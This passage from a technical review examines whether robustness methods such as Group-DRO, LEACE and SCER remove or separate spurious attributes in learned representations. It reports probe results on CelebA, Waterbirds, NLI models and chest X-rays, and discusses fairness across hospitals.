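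A probe's weights therefore don't isolate the attribute, which is a problem for methods that use them to decide what to delete. The probe's accuracy can also mislead. When Kumar and colleagues trained language models to hide negation words from a probe, its accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that depended on how strongly the words were correlated with the label. One would expect this even if the representation held no information about the words beyond what the label gives. But they also show that probe accuracy can be the same whether or not a representation still contains the attribute.

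They also measured whether a classifier uses the attribute, by changing it in artificial sentences and recording how much the prediction changed.

### Gender in a Group-DRO network

Deng and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of Group-DRO's representation. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a common type of image classifier, to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and then froze them for three tests:

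- They fitted a new head to validation images in which the groups were balanced, as in last-layer retraining.
- They fitted a new head to the original, unbalanced training images.
- They fitted a linear gender probe to validation images and scored it on test images.

In a separate experiment, the trained networks received 30 more epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary ERM training on the original data. The table includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network with ERM and then a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. All figures are averages over three runs.

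| | ERM | JTT | Last-layer retraining | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, original head | 43.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 86.3% |
| Worst group, fresh balanced head | 83.3% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Worst group, fresh biased head | 40.0% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Worst group, after 30 more epochs of ERM | 40.9% | 42.8% | 43.7% | 42.6% |
| Gender probe | 93.2% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 92.5% |

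The networks' worst-group accuracies differ by up to 42 points with their original heads, but by no more than 6 points with new heads fitted to the same data. The results with balanced heads support Izmailov and colleagues' earlier finding that ERM and Group-DRO learn core features of similar quality.

Kumar and colleagues' objection largely doesn't apply to the gender probe's 92.5% result, because a probe relying on the hair-colour label alone would reach only about 58%. The result still doesn't show that the original head uses gender. Deng and colleagues also did not probe an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the gender information comes from training.

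The fresh biased head is a different kind of test because it is trained to predict hair colour, without gender labels. Its low worst-group accuracy could mean that it learned to use gender, or that it learned to predict "not blond" too often, since only 15% of the training images show blond hair. If the representation contained only hair colour, the second problem would affect blond women as much as blond men. The study reports only the worst group for this test, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

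Deng and colleagues add that changes in optimisation can affect the result. They fitted the balanced and biased heads with different algorithms as well as different data, so they describe the comparison as a stress test and do not attribute the whole fall from 86.3% to 40.7% to gender.

Continued training gives weaker evidence about what the Group-DRO representation contained, because it can change every layer. A network that started with no information about gender could have learned it during the 30 epochs. The result does show that ordinary training on the old data undid Group-DRO's protection.

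Deng and colleagues also compared the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. They squared the distance between the two averages, divided it by the number of entries in the representation, and averaged the result over the two hair colours. This gave 0.074 for Group-DRO and 0.090 for ERM, or 0.019 and 0.018 with a larger network, ResNet-50. For the two backgrounds in Waterbirds, the values were 0.024 and 0.027. Multiplying every entry by a constant changes this measure without changing what a probe can read, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign in these figures that Group-DRO brings the groups' representations much closer together.

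To check whether the heads used gender, the researchers removed the direction between the average man and the average woman from the representations and measured how accuracy changed in different groups. This direction also contains information about hair colour, because blond hair is more common among the women. The researchers plotted only the size of the changes, not whether accuracy rose or fell, so we can't tell from the results whether a head relied on gender.

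### Adding a penalty on the representation

Deng and colleagues then added this squared distance to the training loss, usually with a weight of 20. They call each group's average a centroid, so the added term is a centroid penalty. The next table also includes Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network.

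| Training method | Gender probe | Gender probe, with penalty | Fresh biased head | Fresh biased head, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| JTT | 93.4% | 86.6% | 36.5% | 42.2% |
| LfF | 90.6% | 61.4% | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.9% | 67.5% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Group-DRO | 92.5% | 72.2% | 40.7% | 64.1% |

With Group-DRO, the penalty lowered the probe's accuracy by 20 points and raised the fresh head's worst-group accuracy by 23 points. The head's training images, including their shortage of blond people, were the same in both cases. This suggests that gender caused at least part of the original failure, though the penalty may also have changed the representation in other ways.

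When the spurious attribute was harder to read from the features, a new head did not reliably achieve higher worst-group accuracy. The probe was less accurate on the last-layer retraining network (67.5%) than on the Group-DRO network (72.2%), but the new head's worst-group accuracy was also about 20 points lower. The two tests evidently measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

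The penalty brought the averages very close together, but gender could still be read from the features. For Group-DRO, the squared distance between the averages fell from 0.074 to 0.000 after rounding, so the distance itself fell to less than a twelfth of its earlier value. The probe still scored 72.2%. As with the faint copy of S, a small difference can be enough for a linear probe.

Blond men are also hard to align because they make up only 0.9% of the training images. A random batch of 128 images contains about one blond man, but the penalty needs two to compute a new average. With fewer than two, it uses a stored average, which may be out of date.

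The penalty didn't always reduce the squared distance, which rose slightly from 0.019 to 0.022 with Group-DRO and ResNet-50. After 30 more epochs of ERM, the Group-DRO network's worst-group accuracy was only slightly higher with the penalty (44.4%) than without it (42.6%).

With the original head, the penalty raised Group-DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA only from 86.3% to 88.0%. It helped more when there were two spurious attributes. On a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise smiling and the spurious attributes were gender and age, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 68.3%. On UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car, it rose from 74.1% to 87.5%. For these two data sets, the researchers selected models by average validation accuracy, which can understate how well the baseline can do.

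### Side effects on other attributes

Suppressing information about gender can also suppress information that another task needs. Deng and colleagues fitted probes to predict other attributes from the features of the networks trained to recognise blond hair. The table gives the results for Group-DRO.

| Attribute | Strength of correlation with gender | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy, with penalty |
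|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.79 | 88.4% | 67.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 85.5% | 70.2% |
| Young | 0.44 | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| Attractive | 0.30 | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Open mouth | 0.10 | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Narrow eyes | 0.01 | 85.3% | 85.1% |

The large loss for lipstick is difficult to interpret because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the original lipstick probe may have relied partly on gender. Its accuracy could therefore fall even if the network represented lipsticked mouths as well as before. The stable result for narrow eyes isn't reassuring either. Accuracy was between 85.1% and 85.3% for every network, as would happen if the probes almost always predicted the more common label.

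Combined with last-layer retraining, the penalty also reduced probe accuracy for some attributes that have little to do with gender, by 9.9 points for black hair and 7.4 points for an open mouth.

To test the penalty on a new task, the researchers froze the networks and fitted a new head to recognise smiling. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for Group-DRO, but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% for JTT. Deng and colleagues conclude that the penalty partly suppresses gender and that its usefulness must be checked for each new task. They did not compare it with other methods that change the representation in similar ways.

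### Keeping the attribute but separating it

Training could change how a network encodes a spurious feature without removing it. In *Towards Understanding Why Group Robustness Methods Work*, Raymond, Alvarado and colleagues (2024) studied methods that, like Group-DRO, divide the training data into groups by label and spurious feature. They found that both these methods and ERM retain spurious information in the representation, even when it is irrelevant to the task. They attribute the robust methods' success to training that separates spurious features from core features more clearly and pushes the head towards being orthogonal to the spurious ones, so that changes along the spurious direction don't affect its output.

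The angle between the core and spurious directions matters because a linear head that ignores the spurious direction also loses whatever part of the core feature lies along it. Suppose the network encodes the core feature C along one direction and the spurious attribute S along another, at an angle θ. In the plane of these two directions, a head orthogonal to S retains a fraction sin θ of the strength of C, which is all of it at 90 degrees and half at 30 degrees. If the representation is noisy, the weaker signal leads to more errors.

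Separation isn't enough if the head still benefits from using the attribute. In a single run, Deng and colleagues added a penalty to ERM for aligning the direction between the average features of blond and non-blond people with the direction between those of men and women. Worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with the penalty and 38.3% without it. This is a rough test because these average directions mix hair colour and gender, but the result is consistent with the idea that training must also discourage the head from using gender.

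Raymond and colleagues give the representation a larger role than last-layer retraining results suggest. ERM and Group-DRO networks perform about equally well on most benchmarks once both have a last layer trained on balanced data, so ERM may already separate the features well enough for such a layer to work.

### Language models in which the shortcut became easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov found that training a model to rely less on a shortcut can make the shortcut easier to read from its representation. The methods they tested were not IRM or Group-DRO. Each uses a weak model that captures the shortcut to change how the main model, a pretrained language model called BERT, learns the task:

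- Debiased focal loss multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and 0.64 if p is 0.2.
- Product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the weak model already captures.
- Confidence regularisation trains the main model to imitate another model, whose predictions it makes less confident on examples that the weak model finds easy.

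The researchers measured readability by compression as well as accuracy. Sending the attribute values of 1,000 examples to someone who already has the representations takes 1,000 bits without a probe if the two values are equally common. With a probe, the values are sent in blocks, and a probe fitted to the earlier blocks is used to encode the next one in fewer bits. If this takes 250 bits in total, the compression is 4. Compression is higher when the probe needs fewer examples to learn the attribute, which final accuracy may not show.

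The next table shows results for MultiNLI, where the shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if the other sentence contains all its words. The second column gives the main model's accuracy on HANS pairs where this assumption is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | – | 77.4% | 1.9 |
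| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% | 88.8% | 3.2 |
| Product of experts | 73.1% | 92.0% | 4.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 53.2% | 92.3% | 4.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 74.0% | 93.0% | 4.9 |

Debiased focal loss nearly doubled accuracy on the misleading pairs, but the probe also extracted word overlap most easily from the representation trained with this loss. Extraction became easier still, as measured by compression, when the researchers raised γ to discourage the shortcut more strongly.

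They repeated the comparison with other shortcuts and data sets. In six of seven cases, more robust models tended to have more readable shortcuts, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI, where the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. Some individual methods also went against the overall trend. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, two methods improved accuracy on misleading pairs but made word overlap less readable than ordinary fine-tuning did, as measured by compression.

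The label probably doesn't explain the main result, because Mendelson and Belinkov saw the same trends when they probed examples with each label separately. Better learning of the task might explain some of it, because a model may have to detect that the words overlap and then compare their order to judge a misleading pair correctly. Mendelson and Belinkov say that information about a shortcut isn't necessarily harmful, and suggest that recognising negation may help a model generalise.

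Their study shows that a model can become more robust while its representation reveals more about the shortcut, but not that Group-DRO has this effect. In Deng and colleagues' study, the gender probe was slightly less accurate after Group-DRO than after ERM.

### A reweighting method that reduced attribute information

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, found that changing the weights of training examples can reduce the spurious information in a representation. They estimated the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They first fitted a logistic-regression probe that gives a probability p(a|z) for each attribute value a, given a representation z. If p(a) is the overall frequency of that value, the estimate is the average over all examples of

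Σₐ p(a|z) · log( p(a|z) / p(a) )

This is zero if the probe's probabilities always equal the overall frequencies. For two equally common values, the maximum is about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

One experiment used a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours. As the correlation between colour and class became stronger, ERM's representation contained more information about colour and less about the class. JTT's representation contained much more information about the class than about colour at most correlation strengths, but not at 99.9%.

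Kumar and colleagues' objection barely applies here, because the test images were coloured at random and so the digits did not predict colour. However, the researchers fitted the probe to the same test images they used to measure the information, and the formula gives confident predictions a high score even when they are wrong. Both problems could inflate the estimates, but neither obviously explains why JTT's estimate is lower than ERM's.

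JTT had less effect on photographs. On Waterbirds, the representation learned with JTT still depended somewhat on the background. On CelebA, Deng and colleagues' gender probe was no less accurate after JTT than after ERM. Differences in the networks and training may explain this. The Colored MNIST network was small, and at a correlation of 99.5% the researchers repeated each misclassified image about 1,100 times. For Waterbirds, they fine-tuned a large pretrained network. The earlier linear model also suggests that an unused feature is more likely to fade in a small network trained from scratch.

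Group-DRO also gives more weight to groups with high losses, so it might reduce colour information on Colored MNIST too. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues did not measure this. They reported mutual information only for ERM, JTT and contrastive learning methods, which pull some pairs of representations together and push others apart.

Correct-N-Contrast pulls together examples with the same label that an ERM model predicts differently, and pushes apart examples with different labels that the model predicts to be the same. On Waterbirds, this reduced the estimated information about the background to 0.002, compared with 0.484 for an ordinary contrastive method. Directly minimising the distance between examples with the same label and different ERM predictions brought the groups' representations much closer together than Correct-N-Contrast did, but the estimate was 0.327. As with the centroid penalty,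 bringing groups closer together did not by itself make the attribute unreadable.

The distance still matters for predictions. The researchers prove that, among examples with the same label, the worst group's loss can exceed the average loss by at most

B · C · D + a term for sampling error

where B limits the size of the head's weights, C is how sharply the loss can change with the output, and D is the largest average distance between the representations of two groups. If the groups' representations are close together, the head has to treat them similarly. The reverse doesn't hold, because a head that gives the attribute no weight can treat the groups equally at any distance.

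Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues also found that further training can easily undo these changes. When they trained the representation with contrastive learning and then fine-tuned all the layers on the biased data, the gap between worst-group and average accuracy became as large as with ERM. This supports the cautious reading of Deng and colleagues' 30 extra epochs, that failure after further training doesn't show that the earlier representation still contained the attribute.

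### Probing networks trained with IRM

There is little direct evidence about IRM. Adragna et al. and Grunenwald et al. kept the representation fixed in their text experiments, so probing it would reveal nothing about IRM's effect.

One could test this on Colored MNIST by training every layer of one network with IRMv1 and of another with ERM, then probing each network's last hidden layer for colour on images coloured red or green at random. Colour would be independent of the digit in these images, so chance accuracy would be 50%. If the probe did much worse on the IRMv1 network, IRMv1 training would have weakened colour in the representation. If the probe did equally well on both networks but the IRMv1 network's predictions no longer followed colour, the improvement would have come from the head.

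## What happens when the attribute is removed on purpose

Researchers have also tried to remove spurious or sensitive attributes by penalising their presence during training or by editing the representation afterwards. These methods can prevent linear classifiers from recovering an attribute, but more flexible classifiers often still can. Even so, worst-group accuracy often improves. But if the attribute is strongly related to the label, removing it can also delete information the task needs.

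### Training against an adversary

According to *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), most methods that remove a sensitive attribute during training combine two losses, one for errors on the task and one for unfairness in the representation. In adversarial training, the second loss comes from an extra classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the representation:

minimise over φ and h, maximise over a: L_label(h∘φ) − λ · L_attribute(a∘φ)

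Here, a is the adversary, L_attribute is its average loss, and λ is the weight on removal. The adversary learns to lower its loss, while the network changes φ to raise it. The objective therefore penalises the network whenever the adversary can predict S from the hidden layer, even if the head gives S no weight.

An adversary given only the representation also penalises core features. Like the probe in the two-feature example, it can partly predict S from C alone, so the network can increase the adversary's loss by weakening C. Giving the adversary the label as well avoids this.

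A representation that hides an attribute from one adversary may still reveal it to another. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that people who receive such a representation may recover the attribute with a more powerful model than the one used to hide it.

### Erasing an attribute with LEACE

LEACE edits a representation after training so that the average vector is the same for every value of the attribute. For any convex loss, a linear classifier then can't predict the attribute with lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This is because replacing each example with the average of its attribute group can't increase the classifier's expected loss. When the groups have the same average, this replacement makes all examples identical, so the classifier gives the same output for each one.

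The edit has three steps:

1. Rescale the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.
2. Delete the directions that are correlated with the attribute. An attribute with two values has only one.
3. Undo the rescaling.

*LEACE* proves that no other linear edit with the same guarantee changes the vectors less, as measured by average squared distance.

On the pooled data of the two-feature example, LEACE turns (C, S) into (C − 0.35·S, 0). It sets the second entry to zero, but it also has to change the first, because C and S are correlated through the label.

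| C | S | Number left after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.65 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.35 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.35 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.65 |

The remaining number averages zero for both values of S, so a linear probe can't predict S. A nonlinear probe can predict it without error, because the number is different for each of the four combinations of label and S. Among examples with the same label, though, a linear probe can partly recover S. For the label +1, the number averages 0.15 when S is +1 and 0.85 when S is −1.

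The same limits appear in real data. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then measured how well a linear head predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the head recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, but refitting the head to the edited vectors raised it again to 15.8 points. LEACE prevents a linear model from predicting gender across all the biographies together, but not among people with the same profession.

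He et al. tested LEACE on CelebA with four pretrained networks and 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. They measured classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. After LEACE, linear classifiers predicting the sensitive attribute on new images scored about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

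They also applied LEACE to the chest X-rays described earlier, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. The table shows AUROCs and includes their own variant, which erases only the directions that separate patients with a tube from patients without one who have the same diagnosis.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | Within-diagnosis variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
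| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the diagnosis much harder for a linear classifier to predict, because it gave patients with and without tubes the same average score even though their disease rates differ greatly. Collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without. The within-diagnosis variant avoided most of this loss and hid the tube about as well. In the two-feature example, it would leave (C, 0.35·C), removing S completely, but in the X-rays a neural network could still detect the tube.

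LEACE reduces task performance more when the task and the attribute are strongly related. On CelebA, where most task-attribute pairs were only weakly related, linear classifiers' scores fell by less than 0.02 on average. A poorly chosen edit can also make an attribute easier to detect. When He and colleagues subtracted the average difference between patients with and without tubes from the X-ray vectors, a neural network's score for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis rose by 0.07 to 0.14.

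Nonlinear erasure is unlikely to be a general solution. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Separating birds from backgrounds

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove information about the background from frozen representations of Waterbirds images. They knew the background type of every training image and had masks showing which pixels belonged to the bird, but they still found removal difficult because the representations mixed information about the bird and the background.

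One method measures whether each entry of the representation responds more to the bird or to the background, then deletes those that respond mostly to the background. With a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, keeping the 100 entries most specific to the bird raised a linear head's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, deleting entries didn't help, probably because individual entries responded to both bird and background.

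The researchers then learned a linear transformation that splits the representation into three parts. The first predicts the bird, the second predicts the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original vector. They gave the four groups equal weight and penalised statistical dependence between the first two parts. A head that used only the bird part reached 78.7%. Keeping just the 20 directions in which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% that they estimated a linear head could reach with balanced training data.

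This result is better than the one a fresh biased head achieved on Group-DRO's representation of CelebA, although the data and networks differ. The transformation evidently made the background harder for a new head to exploit. The researchers didn't probe the bird part for the background, so we don't know how much background information it still contained.

Removal also wasn't necessary for high accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues had achieved higher accuracy with ImageNet features by fitting a new head on balanced images, without deleting anything from the features.

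### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. Often, an image is altered in two ways, for instance by cropping, and the network is trained to give both versions similar representations. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that these alterations can favour spurious features. If cropping obscures the bird more often than the water, the network can match the two versions more reliably by encoding the water.

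Balancing the groups during this training did not consistently help. On one dataset, it lowered worst-group accuracy by up to 19 points, even though the head was later fitted on balanced data.

LateTVG needs no labels for the spurious attribute. It passes one version of an image through the normal network and another through a copy whose smallest late-layer weights are set to zero. The network then learns to give both versions similar representations. The researchers expected this to discourage easily learned features, which they believe are concentrated in the late layers.

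Classifiers were trained on the representations to distinguish groups with the same label but different attributes. A higher error means that the attribute is harder to read from the representation. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs in which the surroundings are the spurious attribute.

| Data | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, LateTVG | Error in reading the attribute, standard | Error in reading the attribute, LateTVG |
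|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 21.4% | 27.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

These figures show that LateTVG only modestly reduced spurious information, although Hamidieh and colleagues describe it as removing that information. A classifier could still identify the background in about 86% of Waterbirds images. Because the heads were fitted on balanced data, the gains in worst-group accuracy probably came mainly from better core features.

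### Penalties on group averages

The centroid penalty that Deng and colleagues added to Group-DRO brings the groups' average representations closer together. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, SCER, which also takes the head into account. SCER computes a spurious direction from the differences between groups with the same label, and a core direction from the differences between groups with the same spurious attribute.

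In their theoretical model, the worst group's error is usually

Φ( ½·r_s·m_s − ½·r_c·m_c )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the spurious direction, m_s is its length and r_s is its correlation with the head's weights. The terms m_c and r_c are the same quantities for the core direction. SCER adds a penalty on r_s·m_s and a reward for r_c·m_c to a worst-group loss.

SCER acts on the representation more directly than Group-DRO does, but the network can still satisfy SCER's penalty without removing the spurious feature. The product r_s·m_s is zero if the head's weights are uncorrelated with the spurious direction, however long that direction is, so a head that doesn't use S is enough.

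The table gives worst-group accuracies. The percentages for Colored MNIST are the strength of the correlation in training.

| Data | ERM | Group-DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Colored MNIST, 80% | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Colored MNIST, 99% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
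| Colored MNIST, one group missing | 9.7% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

The large gain on Waterbirds depends on a weak baseline. Izmailov and colleagues got 90.6% from Group-DRO with early stopping, almost the same as SCER. SCER's clearest advantage is on Colored MNIST when examples that contradict the shortcut are very rare or one group is absent, since Group-DRO can't upweight a group that has no examples. At a correlation of 95%, where the comparison isolates SCER's added terms, those terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%.

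Park and colleagues examined the representations with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, keeping similar ones together where possible. ERM's points clustered by background. Within each type of bird, Group-DRO's points still separated by background, while SCER's points mixed. The Group-DRO plot agrees with the probe results, but the SCER plot is weaker evidence because a probe may find differences that a two-dimensional plot hides.

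### Demographic information in medical images

Networks can often infer a patient's race, sex or age from a medical image, even when trained only to detect disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether this information leads to unfair errors. They trained 3,456 networks on one collection of chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and the settings. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the attribute.

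The measure of fairness was the difference between groups in how often the networks missed disease. Networks trained with ERM had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose representations contained more information about an attribute also tended to have larger gaps.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation between probe score and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No disease found | Age | 0.82 |
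| No disease found | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lung | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations don't prove that the encoded attribute caused the gap. A training setting that makes a network rely on age could increase both.

On new images from the same source, both Group-DRO and DANN, an adversarial method, could nearly close the fairness gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Group-DRO's reweighting could therefore work for fairness within one hospital system without a loss term that targets the representation.

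But a network that was fair on familiar data was not always fair on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers compared fairness gaps on familiar and new data for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In five, networks with smaller gaps on familiar data tended to have larger gaps on new data. In three others, the correlation between the two gaps was positive but weak.

The researchers then examined 42 combinations of new data source, diagnosis and attribute, keeping only networks whose overall performance was close to that of the best ERM network. Choosing the network that encoded the least information about the attribute gave smaller fairness gaps at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap on data from the training source. When they picked the fairest network from each training method on data from the training source, DANN had the smallest average gap at the new sites,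 ahead of Group-DRO and ERM.

The study plots the difference between Group-DRO and DANN but doesn't give its size in the text. It reports an extremely small p-value for DANN against ERM, but this comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of each method's results. Using more resamples would make the p-value even smaller, so it doesn't indicate a large benefit.

Other work on chest X-rays fits the same pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a large pretrained model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could infer from the images, and had larger fairness gaps than the radiologists.

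### Whether removal is desirable

Yang and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information may be key to keeping models fair at new hospitals. The relation between age and disease may differ there, and a network can't use information about age that its representation doesn't contain. They add that removal would be wrong where the attribute is a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer.

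Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A model whose representation had the same distribution for men and women would have to predict breast cancer equally often in both, which would make it less accurate. This objection applies to ordinary adversarial training and LEACE whenever the disease is more common in one group. LEACE's loss of accuracy on the chest-tube data is an example.

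Conditioning on the diagnosis solves that problem but can create another. Suppose that 80% of the sick patients in one group have severe disease, compared with 20% in the other. To give sick patients the same distribution of representations in both groups, a network must either stop encoding severity or represent some mild cases in one group like severe cases in the other. Patients with similar disease could then get different predictions because of their group. This problem is smaller if the disease looks much the same in both groups.

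Petersen and colleagues also point out that equal error rates don't require an invariant representation. The results on familiar data support this, because Group-DRO nearly closed the gaps. The results at new hospitals favour removal, though they measure only gaps in error rates and not other kinds of harm. In the same study, networks with smaller gaps between groups in detecting healthy X-rays tended to have larger gaps in how well their stated probabilities matched the true rates. Petersen and colleagues expected this conflict, which follows from known results about fairness.

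Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove more generally that removing an attribute can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. They call removal effective if ERM's representation would contain information about the attribute and the new one contains none, and harmless if the new representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label at test time.

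The proof first shows that if ERM encodes the attribute, features related to it must help predict the label in training, even when the core features are known. It then shows that if removal is harmless, those features must not help at test time. These can't both be true of the same distribution, so removal can be both effective and harmless only if the bias in the training data is absent from the test data.

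The first step relies on the assumption that ERM ignores features that don't help predict the label. Real networks don't always do this. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier, for example, encoded race. Removing such information need not harm predictions, even on familiar data, but it can't improve the best possible predictions there either. Jones and colleagues are therefore right that accuracy on familiar data is a poor reason for removal. Their theorem is consistent with DANN's results at new hospitals, because the distribution had changed there.

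Requiring invariance across many hospitals can also discard features that are useful in only some of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each additional environment adds a constraint, so fewer features satisfy all of them. In the linear theorems, these constraints also let IRM exclude spurious features, so adding environments can improve protection against spurious features while discarding useful information.

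Sometimes no useful representation is invariant. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) considers hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. Suppose the log-odds of a diagnosis are (ln 3)·C + γ, where γ is 1 at one hospital and −1 at another. When C = +1, the chance of a diagnosis is 89% at the first hospital and 52% at the second, so IRM's constraint excludes C, as it does when label proportions vary between environments.

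One paper proposes modelling the difference between hospitals instead of requiring it to vanish. Its model learns one representation for all hospitals and a separate shift γ for each, and assumes the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero. For a new hospital, whose shift is unknown, the model averages over this distribution. The paper reports that the model outperformed invariant-learning methods across a range of tests.

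This approach helps if hospitals differ in how readily they diagnose a disease, but a single shift per hospital can't correct for a spurious feature whose relation to the label changes. In the two-feature example, the labels are equally common in both environments, so the best shift is zero in each. The model would learn the same logit as ERM and predict according to S whenever S and C disagree. The approach is designed to perform well on average at hospitals that resemble those in training, not to protect against a correlation that reverses.
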